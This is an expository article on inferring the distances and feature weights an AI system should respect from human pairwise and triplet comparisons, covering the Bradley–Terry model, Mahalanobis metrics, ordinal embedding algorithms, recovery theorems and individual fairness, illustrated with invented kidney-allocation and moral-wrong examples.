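# Inferring the similarities and weights an AI system should respect from human comparisons

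## Comparisons, distances and weights

Comparative judgment is a way of finding out what people value by asking them to compare things instead of scoring each one. A rater might say which of two chatbot replies is better, or which of two hospital patients is more like a third. Statistical methods turn many such answers into a distance, which shows which cases count as alike, or a set of weights, which shows how much each consideration matters. A distance or set of weights inferred in this way for an AI system to respect is a value structure. It describes what people want from the system, which may differ from any preferences the system already shows.

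The method suits AI because nobody can write out in advance everything a system should and should not do. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it.

Raters answer two kinds of question. In a pairwise preference, they say which of two items is better, and in a triplet comparison, they say whether item i is more like j or k. In the odd-one-out form of the triplet, the rater sees three items and picks the least similar, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. According to *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (Tversky, 1992), a memoir of the American psychologist, Coombs already treated preferential choices and similarity judgments as different kinds of data and looked for one geometry that could represent both.

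### Why not ask for scores?

In theory, asking people for comparisons instead of scores should only lose information. Someone who rates an image from 0 to 100 picks among a hundred or so values, while someone who picks the better of two images supplies a single bit. Scores can also be sorted to produce comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to the scoring or the comparing version of the same questions. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors.

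| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
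| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate every time. Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two things by some process that works better than scoring each and subtracting. But taglines and search results have no right answer, so "error" in those two rows means disagreement among participants. Those rows are also the closest to value judgments, and their gaps (two and five points) are among the three smallest in the table. The case for comparing is therefore much stronger for distances between cities than for judgments that resemble ethical ones.

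*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on judgments of taste. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (which equals 1 when all rankings coincide), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons in control runs with equal numbers of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that raters work faster and agree more when they make comparisons.

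One problem with scores is that one rater's 4 is another's 3. In *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019) recall the psychologist Roger Shepard's objection about measuring sensation, that an unknown function relates what a person feels to the number they report. Triplet answers depend less on that function because nobody reports a magnitude.

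Comparisons lack a scale. Zhao and colleagues could rank the paintings from comparisons alone, but to rate a painting 4 they had to anchor the ranking to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, comparing also gives a smaller overall error than rating only if its noise is low enough to make up for how little information each answer contains. They advise first trying both methods on a few items with known answers, but questions of value usually have no known answers.

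### Weights, and the choices they predict

Suppose that two patients need one kidney, and that only two things matter: the years of life each would gain, and how many dependents each has. (The case is invented, and simpler than those researchers have put to real participants.) Each of these measurable properties is a feature, so a patient becomes a short list of numbers, $x = (\text{years}, \text{dependents})$. Ana would gain twenty years and has no dependents. Ben would gain ten and has two. If each year has weight 0.1 and each dependent weight 0.5, a patient's score is the weighted sum

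$$r(x) = w^\top x = 0.1 \times \text{years} + 0.5 \times \text{dependents}.$$

Ana scores 2.0. Ben scores 1.0 for the years and 1.0 for the dependents, so the two tie.

Real people do not choose the higher score every time, and the Bradley–Terry model describes how often they do:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

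The log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's lead in score. When the scores are equal, people choose each option half the time. If Ben had one dependent instead of two, his score would drop to 1.5, Ana would lead by 0.5, and people would choose Ana about 62% of the time.

Under this model, the ratio of the weights reflects what people care about. Here the ratio is 0.5 to 0.1, so one dependent counts for as much as five years of life. Doubling both weights would keep the ratio the same but make the choices more decisive. Ana's lead over the one-dependent Ben would become 1.0, and her share would be about 73%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently people act on what they care about.

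An analyst can't observe the weights directly and has to infer them from choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that with a weighted sum this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the options' features, which finds the $w$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. They also note that the analyst can recover only differences in score. For example, adding ten points to every patient's score changes no predicted choice.

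Bradley–Terry is a thin modelling assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it as deliberately minimal, without claiming that human values are a single number.

### Distances and ideal points

A distance gives each pair of cases a number, small for cases that count as alike and large for cases that do not. Plain straight-line distance will not do for patients, because it would treat a difference of one year as equal to a difference of one dependent. The Mahalanobis distance corrects this with a matrix $M$:

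$$d_M(x, y) = \sqrt{(x - y)^\top M\,(x - y)}.$$

In words: take the differences between two cases, feature by feature, then weight and combine them. The entries on the diagonal of $M$ set how much each feature counts, and the entries off it let features act together. (Mathematicians require $M$ to be positive semidefinite, which keeps the quantity under the root from going negative.)

Let $M$ have 0.01 for years and 0.25 for dependents on its diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. Ana and Ben differ by ten years and two dependents, so their squared distance is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$, and their distance is about 1.41. Cal, who would gain eighteen years and has no dependents, is only 0.2 from Ana.

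*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model to triplets. The log-odds that a rater calls Cal more similar to Ana than Ben is equal the squared distance from Ana to Ben minus the squared distance from Ana to Cal. Here that is $2 - 0.04 = 1.96$, so about 88% of answers should name Cal. As with weights, the analyst has to estimate $M$ from the answers. When nobody has listed the features, other methods build a map of the cases from triplet answers alone.

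Coombs's ideal-point model uses distance to explain preference. Each person has a favourite location $u$ in the space of features, and prefers whichever option lies nearer to it:

$$\text{prefer } x_i \text{ to } x_j \quad\text{when}\quad d_M(x_i, u) < d_M(x_j, u).$$

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) models people as sharing one distance but each having their own ideal point, so they can agree about which things are alike and still want different ones.

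The model fits some matters much better than others. Tversky contrasts temperature, where most people prefer something in the middle, with money, where more is better. Years of life are like money. Suppose an official's ideal recipient would gain twenty years and has two dependents. Ana and Ben both lie at distance 1 from that point, so they tie again, which seems fine. But a patient who would gain thirty years and has two dependents also lies at distance 1, and so ranks no higher than Ben despite gaining twenty more years. Moving the ideal point very far out, towards more years and more dependents, fixes this problem. Comparing distances to such a remote point is nearly equivalent to comparing weighted sums.

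### Alike is not the same as equally good

Ana and Ben have equal claims on the kidney but little in common. Ana and Cal are nearly identical, but Cal's score is lower, at 1.8, so people should prefer Ana about 55% of the time. Even with perfect data, we could not infer who should get the kidney from how similar the patients are, or infer their similarity from their ranking.

Choices and similarity judgments also differ psychologically. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, give the example of three applicants for a teaching job. Deciding which of them to interview first is a choice, while deciding which is most like a previous teacher is a similarity judgment. In the similarity judgment, the previous teacher is the target, and properties that an applicant shares with the target count towards the answer. The Mahalanobis formula doesn't capture this, because a shared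 property adds a difference of zero. In a choice, properties that all the options share may be irrelevant. Medin and colleagues nevertheless think the two processes are closely related, because a person who chooses may be comparing each option with some unstated standard, which is roughly what an ideal point is.

A judgment that two things are "more alike" must also specify in what respect, as Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) insist in *Respects for Similarity*. In the kidney example, if raters judge only how similar the patients' *claims* are, the right matrix is $M = ww^\top$, with 0.01 and 0.25 on the diagonal and 0.05 off it. The distance between two patients then equals the gap between their scores, so Ana and Ben are at distance zero. Olson and colleagues specify the respect in their sample question, which asks experts to compare chest X-rays in terms of the evidence for pneumonia.

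### What it means to respect the structure

One way is to treat the distance as a limit on unequal treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the definition of individual fairness that later work builds on. The system assigns each person $x$ a lottery over outcomes, $L(x)$, and for every two people

$$D\big(L(x), L(y)\big) \le d(x, y),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two lotteries are. When the outcome is just "kidney" or "no kidney", $D$ can be the difference between the two people's chances. The difference in treatment may not exceed the distance between the people.

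In the original matrix, Ana and Cal are 0.2 apart, so if Ana has a 60% chance of the kidney, Cal must have at least 40%. That leaves Ben with no chance, although his score equals Ana's. The constraint still holds because Ben is far enough from both of them to allow the difference. Under the claims-only matrix, Ana and Ben must have equal chances, and Cal's must be within twenty points of theirs. Chances of 40%, 40% and 20% for Ana, Ben and Cal would pass, but so would 27%, 27% and 46%, which favour the patient with the weakest claim. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a distance does not settle who should get the good outcome, and they leave that to a separate objective. They also took the distance as given, while conceding that justifying access to one was among the hardest parts of their framework. Triplet comparisons are one proposal for obtaining it.

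A reward model, by contrast, does settle who wins. It is a learned function that scores a system's outputs or actions, and training pushes the system towards high scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula and trained an agent on its predictions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

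The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes comparisons as common for reward models, because they are simple and fit naturally with models of choice. But people can no longer interpret the weights. Liu and colleagues list the features a language model supplies to such a scoring function. Even the small LLaMA 7B supplies 4,096 features, and none has a readable label such as "dependents".

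Training can also exaggerate a slight preference. People choose Ana over Ben 62% of the time when he has one dependent, but a system that maximises the score would choose her every time. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues warn that when this penalty is weak, a small gap in reward can change a large share of the system's behaviour.

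A system can also use the structure to generalise from judged cases to new ones. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a household robot that is penalised for stealing candy and should learn to avoid similar wrongs without committing each one first. Their method predicts the value of a new action from the values of judged actions, using the similarities between actions to determine how much each past judgment counts. With this method, a patient who would gain nineteen years and has no dependents would get a verdict close to Ana's. If the distance is wrong, the system will apply verdicts to the wrong cases, however carefully people made the original judgments.

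### What each kind of evidence can show

Olson and colleagues prove that their algorithm's estimate of $M$ approaches the true matrix as the numbers of individuals and computing steps grow, if a true Mahalanobis distance exists and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their simulations confirm that the algorithm works on data that fit these assumptions, but neither the proof nor the simulations show whether human raters fit them.

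Experiments with people are needed to show whether real similarity judgments behave like distances and whether someone asked the same moral question twice gives the same answer. Machine-learning experiments instead test whether a system that has this structure behaves better than one without it, by whatever measure the experimenters chose.

Audits of the preference data that developers train on can reveal that raters disagree, or that the labels track something nobody meant to reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who favours a confident answer that is wrong. An audit can establish that labellers favoured confident answers, but only the labellers can say whether they would stand by that preference once someone pointed it out, and the stored data seldom include their reply.

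## Building a map of similarity from triplets

The Mahalanobis distance worked for the kidney patients because somebody had already listed the features. No such list exists for many things that people value or condemn. Ordinal embedding needs only triplet answers, which it uses to place each item as a point in space so that items people call alike lie close together. Psychologists have used versions of the method since the 1960s under the name non-metric multidimensional scaling.

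Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, made such maps from the answers of online crowds. The positions reflected whether a necktie was striped or a letter was a vowel, although the algorithm had no information about either.

In an invented example, suppose people's sense of how alike four wrongs are matches their distances on a line, with a white lie at 0, a broken promise at 1, shoplifting at 3 and armed robbery at 7. If asked whether shoplifting is more like the lie or the robbery, people should answer "the lie", because it is 3 away and the robbery is 4 away. Each wrong can be compared with three pairs of the others, which makes twelve questions. The analyst sees only the twelve answers and has to work back to the line.

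### Counting violated answers

Write $(i, j, k)$ for the answer "$i$ is more like $j$ than $k$", and $x_i$ for the position of item $i$ on the map. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, state the goal as

$$\min_{x_1, \dots, x_n} \sum_{(i,j,k)} \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 > \lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the map contradicts an answer and 0 otherwise, so the goal is to find a map that contradicts as few answers as possible.

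This count is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. If robbery is at 5 instead of 7, it is nearer to shoplifting than the lie is, which violates one answer. Moving robbery to 5.5 still violates that answer. An algorithm that improves the map in small steps therefore gets no indication from the count that it is moving robbery in the right direction until robbery passes 6. Placing all the items at the same point also reduces the count to zero, because no distance is then greater than any other, but the resulting map is useless.

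### Four substitutes for the count

Practical algorithms replace the count with a penalty that changes gradually. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the squared distance between $i$ and $j$.

Generalised non-metric scaling gives an answer no penalty if $k$ is farther from $i$ than $j$ is by a margin of at least 1 in squared distance. Otherwise, the penalty is the shortfall. The margin removes the useless solution of putting all the items at one point, which would now add a penalty of 1 per answer. The algorithm searches over the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between positions, and recovers the positions at the end. Squared distances are sums and differences of the table's entries, which makes the penalty convex, so going downhill leads to its lowest value. But the table has $n^2$ entries for $n$ items, and strictly limiting the number of dimensions would make the problem non-convex.

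The crowd kernel of Tamuz and colleagues instead assumes that people err, and gives each answer a probability:

$$p_{ijk} = \frac{\mu + \delta_{ik}}{2\mu + \delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik}},$$

where $\mu$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction stable. The algorithm looks for the map that makes the recorded answers most probable. When $\mu$ is negligible, only the ratio of the two distances matters, so doubling the size of the map changes nothing.

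Stochastic triplet embedding uses a different probability, $p_{ijk} = \sigma(\delta_{ik} - \delta_{ij})$. This is the same Bradley–Terry model for triplets that Olson and colleagues use, except that the positions are fitted freely instead of computed from known features. Here the size of the map does matter, because a larger map implies more reliable answers. A variant called t-STE uses a curve with heavier tails, so that a few badly wrong answers distort the map less.

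Terada and Luxburg (2014) introduced soft ordinal embedding in *Local Ordinal Embedding*. The version that Vankadara and colleagues tested penalises a shortfall as generalised non-metric scaling does, but it uses plain distances instead of squared ones and adjusts the points' positions directly. Its penalty is not convex, so in principle the search can get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

The table shows what each method charges for the answer "shoplifting is more like the lie than the robbery", first with robbery in its true place and then with robbery at 5. (It uses natural logarithms and sets $\mu$ to zero.)

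| Method | Penalty for one answer | Robbery at 7 | Robbery at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised non-metric scaling | $\max(0,\ 1 + \delta_{ij} - \delta_{ik})$ | 0 | 6 |
| Crowd kernel | $-\log p_{ijk}$, from the ratio of distances | 0.45 | 1.18 |
| Stochastic triplet embedding | $-\log p_{ijk}$, from the difference of squares | 0.001 | 5.01 |
| Soft ordinal embedding | $\max(0,\ 1 + \sqrt{\delta_{ij}} - \sqrt{\delta_{ik}})$ | 0 | 2 |

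*Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2026) describes a typical run of soft ordinal embedding. The algorithm starts from random positions, takes a small batch of triplets, shifts the points to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for a fixed number of passes. The researchers keep the map that violated the smallest share of triplets. The items were medical studies, and a language model supplied the answers.

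### Which algorithm works best

Vankadara and colleagues ran ten algorithms in about 500 experiments on 15 datasets of 300 to 581,012 items. The items had known positions (images of handwritten digits, for instance, were described by their pixels), and the researchers computed the triplet answers from the distances between those positions. They could therefore compare each map with the known positions, which nobody can do with human raters.

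Soft ordinal embedding reconstructed the positions best and was the only method that brought the share of violated answers close to zero on every dataset in the convergence tests. With plentiful triplets, generalised non-metric scaling and the crowd kernel in its Gram-matrix form were usually the worst. Convexity therefore helped little, because most of the non-convex methods did not get stuck in local optima, although a neural network that the researchers had designed for the task sometimes did.

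Ghosh, Chen and Yue (2019), in *Landmark Ordinal Embedding*, try to reduce computation by picking a few landmark items, ranking all the others by distance from each landmark, and computing the map from the rankings. Their method needs more data, but they report dramatic savings in computation. Vankadara and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage for landmark methods in either running time or accuracy.

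Soft ordinal embedding also lost its lead when Vankadara and colleagues corrupted the answers moderately or heavily. It then performed about as well as stochastic triplet embedding, t-STE and a version of the crowd kernel that moves the points directly. Judgments about values are likely to be noisy too. For small numbers of items and dimensions, the researchers consider several of the non-convex methods equally suitable.

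### Four items leave the spacing loose

A map can fit every answer and still be inaccurate. Moving the four wrongs from 0, 1, 3 and 7 to 0, 1, 3.5 and 8 changes none of the twelve answers. The first gap stays the same while the other two grow, so the new map is not a stretched copy of the old one.

The freedom is much greater than that. If the lie is at 0 and the promise is at 1, shoplifting can be anywhere beyond 2, and robbery anywhere beyond twice shoplifting's position. A map with robbery at 700 fits as well as one with robbery at 7. This would matter to a system like the one Wynn and colleagues propose, which uses similarity to decide how far a verdict on one act carries over to another.

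Adding more items makes the map more precise. If we add burglary at 4.5, some of the new answers set an upper limit on robbery's position. If shoplifting stays at 3, robbery must now lie between 6 and 9.

### When the answers fix the map

Shifting, rotating, reflecting or rescaling a whole map changes no triplet answer, so the answers can't determine its position, orientation, handedness or scale. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved that comparisons among enough items determine everything else about the map, as researchers had conjectured since the 1960s. Their theorem requires comparisons between all pairs of pairs, such as whether $i$ is more like $j$ than $k$ is like $l$. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended the result to triplets.

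The conditions are strict. The items must really be points in a space whose number of dimensions the analyst knows, and the analyst must have the correct answer to every possible question. The fitted map may not violate any of them. As the number of items grows, they must also fill a bounded, connected region without leaving holes. Any such map then approaches the true one, apart from shifts, rotations, reflections and scale. (With triplets, the guarantee can fail near the edge of an awkwardly shaped region.)

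The requirement of a connected region matters when items fall into separate groups. If a line has one dense group of items between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 11, stretching the second group to run from 10 to 12 changes no triplet answer, however many items each group contains. If the cases people are judging form separate groups like these, their answers may give little information about how a difference within one group compares with a difference within another.

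Arias-Castro's proof shows why triplets from a dense region leave the map little freedom. Once the items fill the region, any map that respects the triplets must send points at equal distances from an item to points at equal distances from its image. Otherwise, moving one of the points slightly farther away would violate a triplet. Isosceles triangles therefore stay isosceles, and equilateral triangles stay equilateral. Arias-Castro then builds equilateral figures on either side of a midpoint to show that midpoints stay midpoints. A continuous map that preserves midpoints keeps straight lines straight and evenly spaced points on them evenly spaced. If it also preserves isosceles triangles, it can only shift, turn, reflect or rescale the region.

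The map may converge slowly as items are added. Let $\varepsilon$ be the greatest distance from any location in the region to its nearest item. Arias-Castro bounds the map's error by a multiple of $\varepsilon$ for comparisons between any two pairs of items, but only by a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for triplets. Halving the bound for triplets therefore requires reducing $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value, which in three dimensions takes about 64 times as many items.

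Mathematicians have since studied other versions of the problem. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved uniqueness for items on a sphere. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) covers maps that place people alongside items based on their preferences, though it gives no method for computing them. Terada and Luxburg argued that with many items, knowing each item's nearest neighbors is enough to recover the map, but Arias-Castro thought their argument had a gap.

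### How many answers it takes

Nobody will answer every question. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ triplets, which for 50 items is 58,800. But most of them are redundant.

No method can guarantee the right order of 50 items along a line with fewer than 214 yes-or-no answers. The items can stand in $50!/2$ different orders, counting mirror images as one, and in the worst case each answer rules out at most half of the orders still possible. Arias-Castro reports that Jamieson and Nowak used a counting argument of this kind to derive a general minimum proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ items.

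Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, worked out how many answers are enough when people make mistakes. They choose questions at random and assume that each answer is more likely right than wrong, independently of the others. With $m$ answers about $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, the map predicts new answers almost as well as the true map would. The shortfall is at most roughly a constant times

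$$\sqrt{\frac{d\, n \log n}{m}}.$$

So the number of answers has to grow in proportion to $d\,n\log n$. For 50 items in 3 dimensions, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 850 answers, or 1.4% of the possible triplets. Jain and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no method can improve on this rate.

The figure of 850 leaves out the constant, which is large. With exactly $d\,n\log n$ answers, the bound in the proof exceeds the largest possible shortfall and so guarantees nothing. In simulations, however, Vankadara and colleagues saw errors drop sharply as the number of error-free answers rose from half of $d\,n\log n$ to the full amount. Below half, on most datasets, no algorithm reconstructed the positions better than a random map. Most of their experiments used twice $d\,n\log n$ answers, which is roughly 1,200 to 1,700 for 50 items in 3 dimensions, depending on the base of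 the logarithm.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, calculated that they needed at least 26,900 answers to map 128 everyday objects in 30 dimensions. They collected 35,000 from each of 77 language models. Collecting as many from people would cost far more.

An analyst who only wants to predict new answers may need to collect fewer. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, study the case where one of the two distances in each question is more than $1 + \alpha$ times the other. With close calls excluded in this way, the number of answers required for $\alpha$ below 1 is proportional to $n/\alpha^2$, regardless of the number of dimensions.

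Choosing informative questions has only a limited advantage over choosing them at random. Tamuz and colleagues picked each new question to be as informative as possible, given the answers so far. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, tried a similar strategy, starting from 2,000 random triplets and repeatedly adding the 1,000 whose answers were most uncertain. The resulting maps predicted triplets somewhat better than maps from random questions but were no better for sorting items into categories. Lohaus and colleagues advise asking as many random questions as possible.

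Jain and colleagues prove that mistakes make it possible to recover the scale of a map, which perfect answers never reveal, provided the analyst knows exactly how the chance of an error depends on the distances. In the stochastic triplet model, people would say 99.9% of the time that shoplifting is more like the lie than the robbery. If the whole map were half the size, they would say so only 85% of the time. The analyst can therefore infer the map's size from the frequency of errors, just as the consistency of choices showed the overall size of the weights for the kidney patients.

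### Too few dimensions, or too many

The analyst usually has to guess the number of dimensions, and guessing too low can ruin the map. In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) prove that, for any number of dimensions $D$ from 240 upwards, there are sets of triplets that some $D$-dimensional map satisfies completely. Every map with fewer than a certain fraction of $D$ dimensions, however, satisfies barely more than half of those same triplets. Placing the items at random on a line, without looking at the answers, would satisfy half on average.

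Such triplets can be made by picking questions at random and answering each by coin flip. A map in $D$ dimensions has enough free coordinates to fit all the answers, but a map in far fewer dimensions has too few, and it does little better than chance because the answers contain no pattern. The construction also needs far more than $D^2$ items, which is 57,600 when $D$ is 240. We can therefore conclude little from it about a few dozen moral cases in three dimensions, where the answers presumably do follow a pattern.

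For small studies, the same proof is more useful as a warning about too many dimensions. Its $D$-dimensional map fits every answer perfectly, even though the answers are pure noise. A perfect fit is therefore evidence that raters share a structure only if the answers greatly outnumber the map's free coordinates.

*Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons* (Kleindessner and von Luxburg, 2016) measures similarity without a low-dimensional map. It scores two items as similar if sorting all the other items by their closeness to each gives nearly the same order. These scores can mislead, because two outliers that are far from each other and from everything else may give the same order and be scored as very similar.

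### Hard in the worst case

Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo also prove a result about computing time. Suppose that some map, possibly just a line, satisfies almost all of the answers, say 99%. Then no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find a map that satisfies noticeably more than 50%, even with unlimited dimensions. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

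The result depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that for a certain family of constraint puzzles, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where almost all the constraints can be satisfied from those where almost none can. It also depends on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

This is compatible with the experiments, in which soft ordinal embedding violated almost no answers, because the theorem covers every possible set of triplets, including ones constructed to be difficult, while Vankadara and colleagues generated theirs from real distances. Human answers probably lie somewhere in between. If an algorithm returns a poor map, the analyst cannot be sure whether no map fits the raters' answers or the algorithm missed one that does. Running several algorithms from several starting positions would help to distinguish these cases, but not conclusively.

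### Error bars for a map

An algorithm returns a single map even when the answers barely constrain it. Lohaus and colleagues propose two ways to measure how much the map could have varied. In the first, the bootstrap, they draw a random 40% of the triplets, fit a map, and repeat this twenty times. They then rotate and rescale the maps to match one another as closely as possible, and record the average $\bar\rho$ and standard deviation $s$ of each distance. The estimated probability that $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$ is

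$$\pi_{ijk} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\rho_{ik} - \bar\rho_{ij}}{s_{ik} + s_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Say shoplifting lies on average 3 from the lie and 4 from the robbery, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6. The probability that it is really closer to the lie is then $\Phi(1)$, or 84%.

The second, Bayesian way starts from a broad assumption about where the points might lie and draws 500 maps that are plausible given the answers. In simulations, both measures of uncertainty rose with more noise and fell with more triplets, and the bootstrap was the more conservative of the two.

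These estimates can help choose the dimension. Lohaus and colleagues generated noisy triplets from digit images that they had reduced to three dimensions. The penalty in stochastic triplet embedding kept falling beyond three dimensions, but the average uncertainty under the bootstrap was lowest at three. A system could also use the estimates to abstain from judging which of two cases is more similar when $\pi_{ijk}$ is close to a half.

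In another simulation, fifty artificial observers each perceived a set of twenty stimuli differently, and the researchers pooled their answers into one map. The more the observers differed, the wider the error bars became. Random noise also widens them, so wide error bars alone don't show whether raters are careless or disagree with each other. Narrow error bars don't show that the type of map is right, either. Lohaus and colleagues note that their estimates can't detect a systematic bias from a badly chosen algorithm or noise model.

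### What the mathematics assumes about raters

The recovery results all assume that the raters share one true map. The uniqueness theorems also assume that the raters never make mistakes.

Jain and colleagues allow for mistakes but assume they are independent. Asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer is then almost certain to give the correct one. But a rater who misunderstands what counts as shoplifting will give the same wrong answer every time, and more answers will only make the wrong map look more certain. To recover the distances themselves, Jain and colleagues also need to know the formula that links distance to error, which must be the same for every question.

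The simulations mostly build in similar assumptions. Vankadara and colleagues either flip each answer with a fixed probability or add random noise to the distances before comparing them. Neither method models raters who get tired, or who judge acts by the harm done in one question and by the intention in the next.

With real raters there is no true map to check against, so researchers usually test whether a map predicts answers that weren't used to build it. Studdiford and colleagues held back 20% of their answers for this. The test can show that a map has fitted noise, but it cannot confirm that the spacing is right. With only the original four wrongs, a map with robbery at 7 and one with robbery at 700 would predict every answer equally well.

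## Learning feature weights and ideal points from comparisons

When the features are already listed, as with the kidney patients, the analyst knows each item's position but not how to measure the distance between them. Metric learning estimates that distance, or "metric", by estimating how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. The same formula can then be applied to patients no rater has seen, whereas a map built from triplets can't place a patient who appeared in none of them.

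### Each answer limits the weights

Suppose four items with two features each are at (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The features have weights $a$ and $b$, so the squared distance between two items is $a$ times the squared difference in the first feature plus $b$ times the squared difference in the second. The squared distance from (0, 0) is $4a$ to (2, 0), $a$ to (1, 0) and $b$ to (0, 1).

Suppose a rater says that (0, 0) is more like (1, 0) than (0, 1). Then $a < b$. The rater also says that (0, 0) is more like (0, 1) than (2, 0), so $b < 4a$. Together, the two answers give

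$$1 < \frac{b}{a} < 4.$$

No other question about these four items can narrow that range. For example, (2, 0) is nearer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1) whatever the weights are. A fifth item at (1.5, 0) would help, because asking whether (0, 0) is more like (1.5, 0) or (0, 1) tests whether the ratio exceeds 2.25.

Letting the two features interact adds a third unknown, the off-diagonal entry $c$. The squared distance from (0, 1) to (1, 0) becomes $a + b - 2c$, while the squared distance from (0, 1) to (0, 0) remains $b$. If a rater finds (0, 1) more like (0, 0) than like (1, 0), then $2c < a$. With $c$ fixed at zero, the model predicts this answer for any positive $a$.

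The same reasoning works for any number of features. Olson and colleagues write the difference between two squared distances as

$$d_M^2(x_i, x_j) - d_M^2(x_i, x_k) = \operatorname{Tr}(C_t M),$$

where $C_t$ is a matrix that the analyst can calculate from the features of the three items. The right-hand side is just a weighted sum of the entries of $M$. A triplet answer reveals its sign, which is a linear inequality on those entries. Ordinal embedding allows no such simplification, because there the squared distances multiply unknown positions by each other.

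Raters who make mistakes will eventually give answers that no $M$ satisfies. To handle this, the Bradley–Terry model replaces each inequality with a probability. Because the log-odds of each answer are linear in $M$, fitting $M$ is logistic regression again, with the added constraint that $M$ be positive semidefinite.

### Three steps to a fairness distance

A matrix for 20 features has 210 separate entries. Olson and colleagues reduce this number by assuming the matrix has low rank, meaning only a few combinations of features affect similarity. The claims-only matrix $ww^\top$ from the kidney example has rank 1 because the total score is the only combination that affects similarity. A matrix of rank $r$ for $p$ features equals $AA^\top$, where $A$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns, so with 20 features and rank 3, $A$ has 60 entries.

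This saving makes the search harder. The penalty to be minimised is the negative logarithm of the recorded answers' probability. It is convex in $M$ but not in $A$, so an algorithm that improves $A$ in small steps can fail to reach the minimum if it starts in the wrong place. Two of the algorithm's three steps find a good starting point.

It begins by ranking people by their distance from one person at a time. When Ana is the reference, each triplet about whether she is more like Ben or Cal counts as a match between them, and whoever is judged less similar to her wins. Rank Centrality turns these matches into a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, so it spends more time at people who are far from Ana. In the original kidney example, Ben and Cal were at squared distances of 2 and 0.04 from her, and 88% of answers named Cal as the more similar. With only these two people,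 the walk spends 88% of its time at Ben and 12% at Cal. The natural logarithms of the unrounded shares differ by 1.96, which is the difference between the squared distances.

Repeating this with each person as the reference gives a table of squared distances in which each row is off by its own unknown constant. Subtracting row and column averages removes the constants and leaves a table of inner products between people, weighted by $M$. The algorithm already has everyone's features, so it can solve for $A$ with an eigenvector calculation that keeps the $r$ strongest combinations of features. Gradient descent then adjusts $A$ to make the recorded answers more probable.

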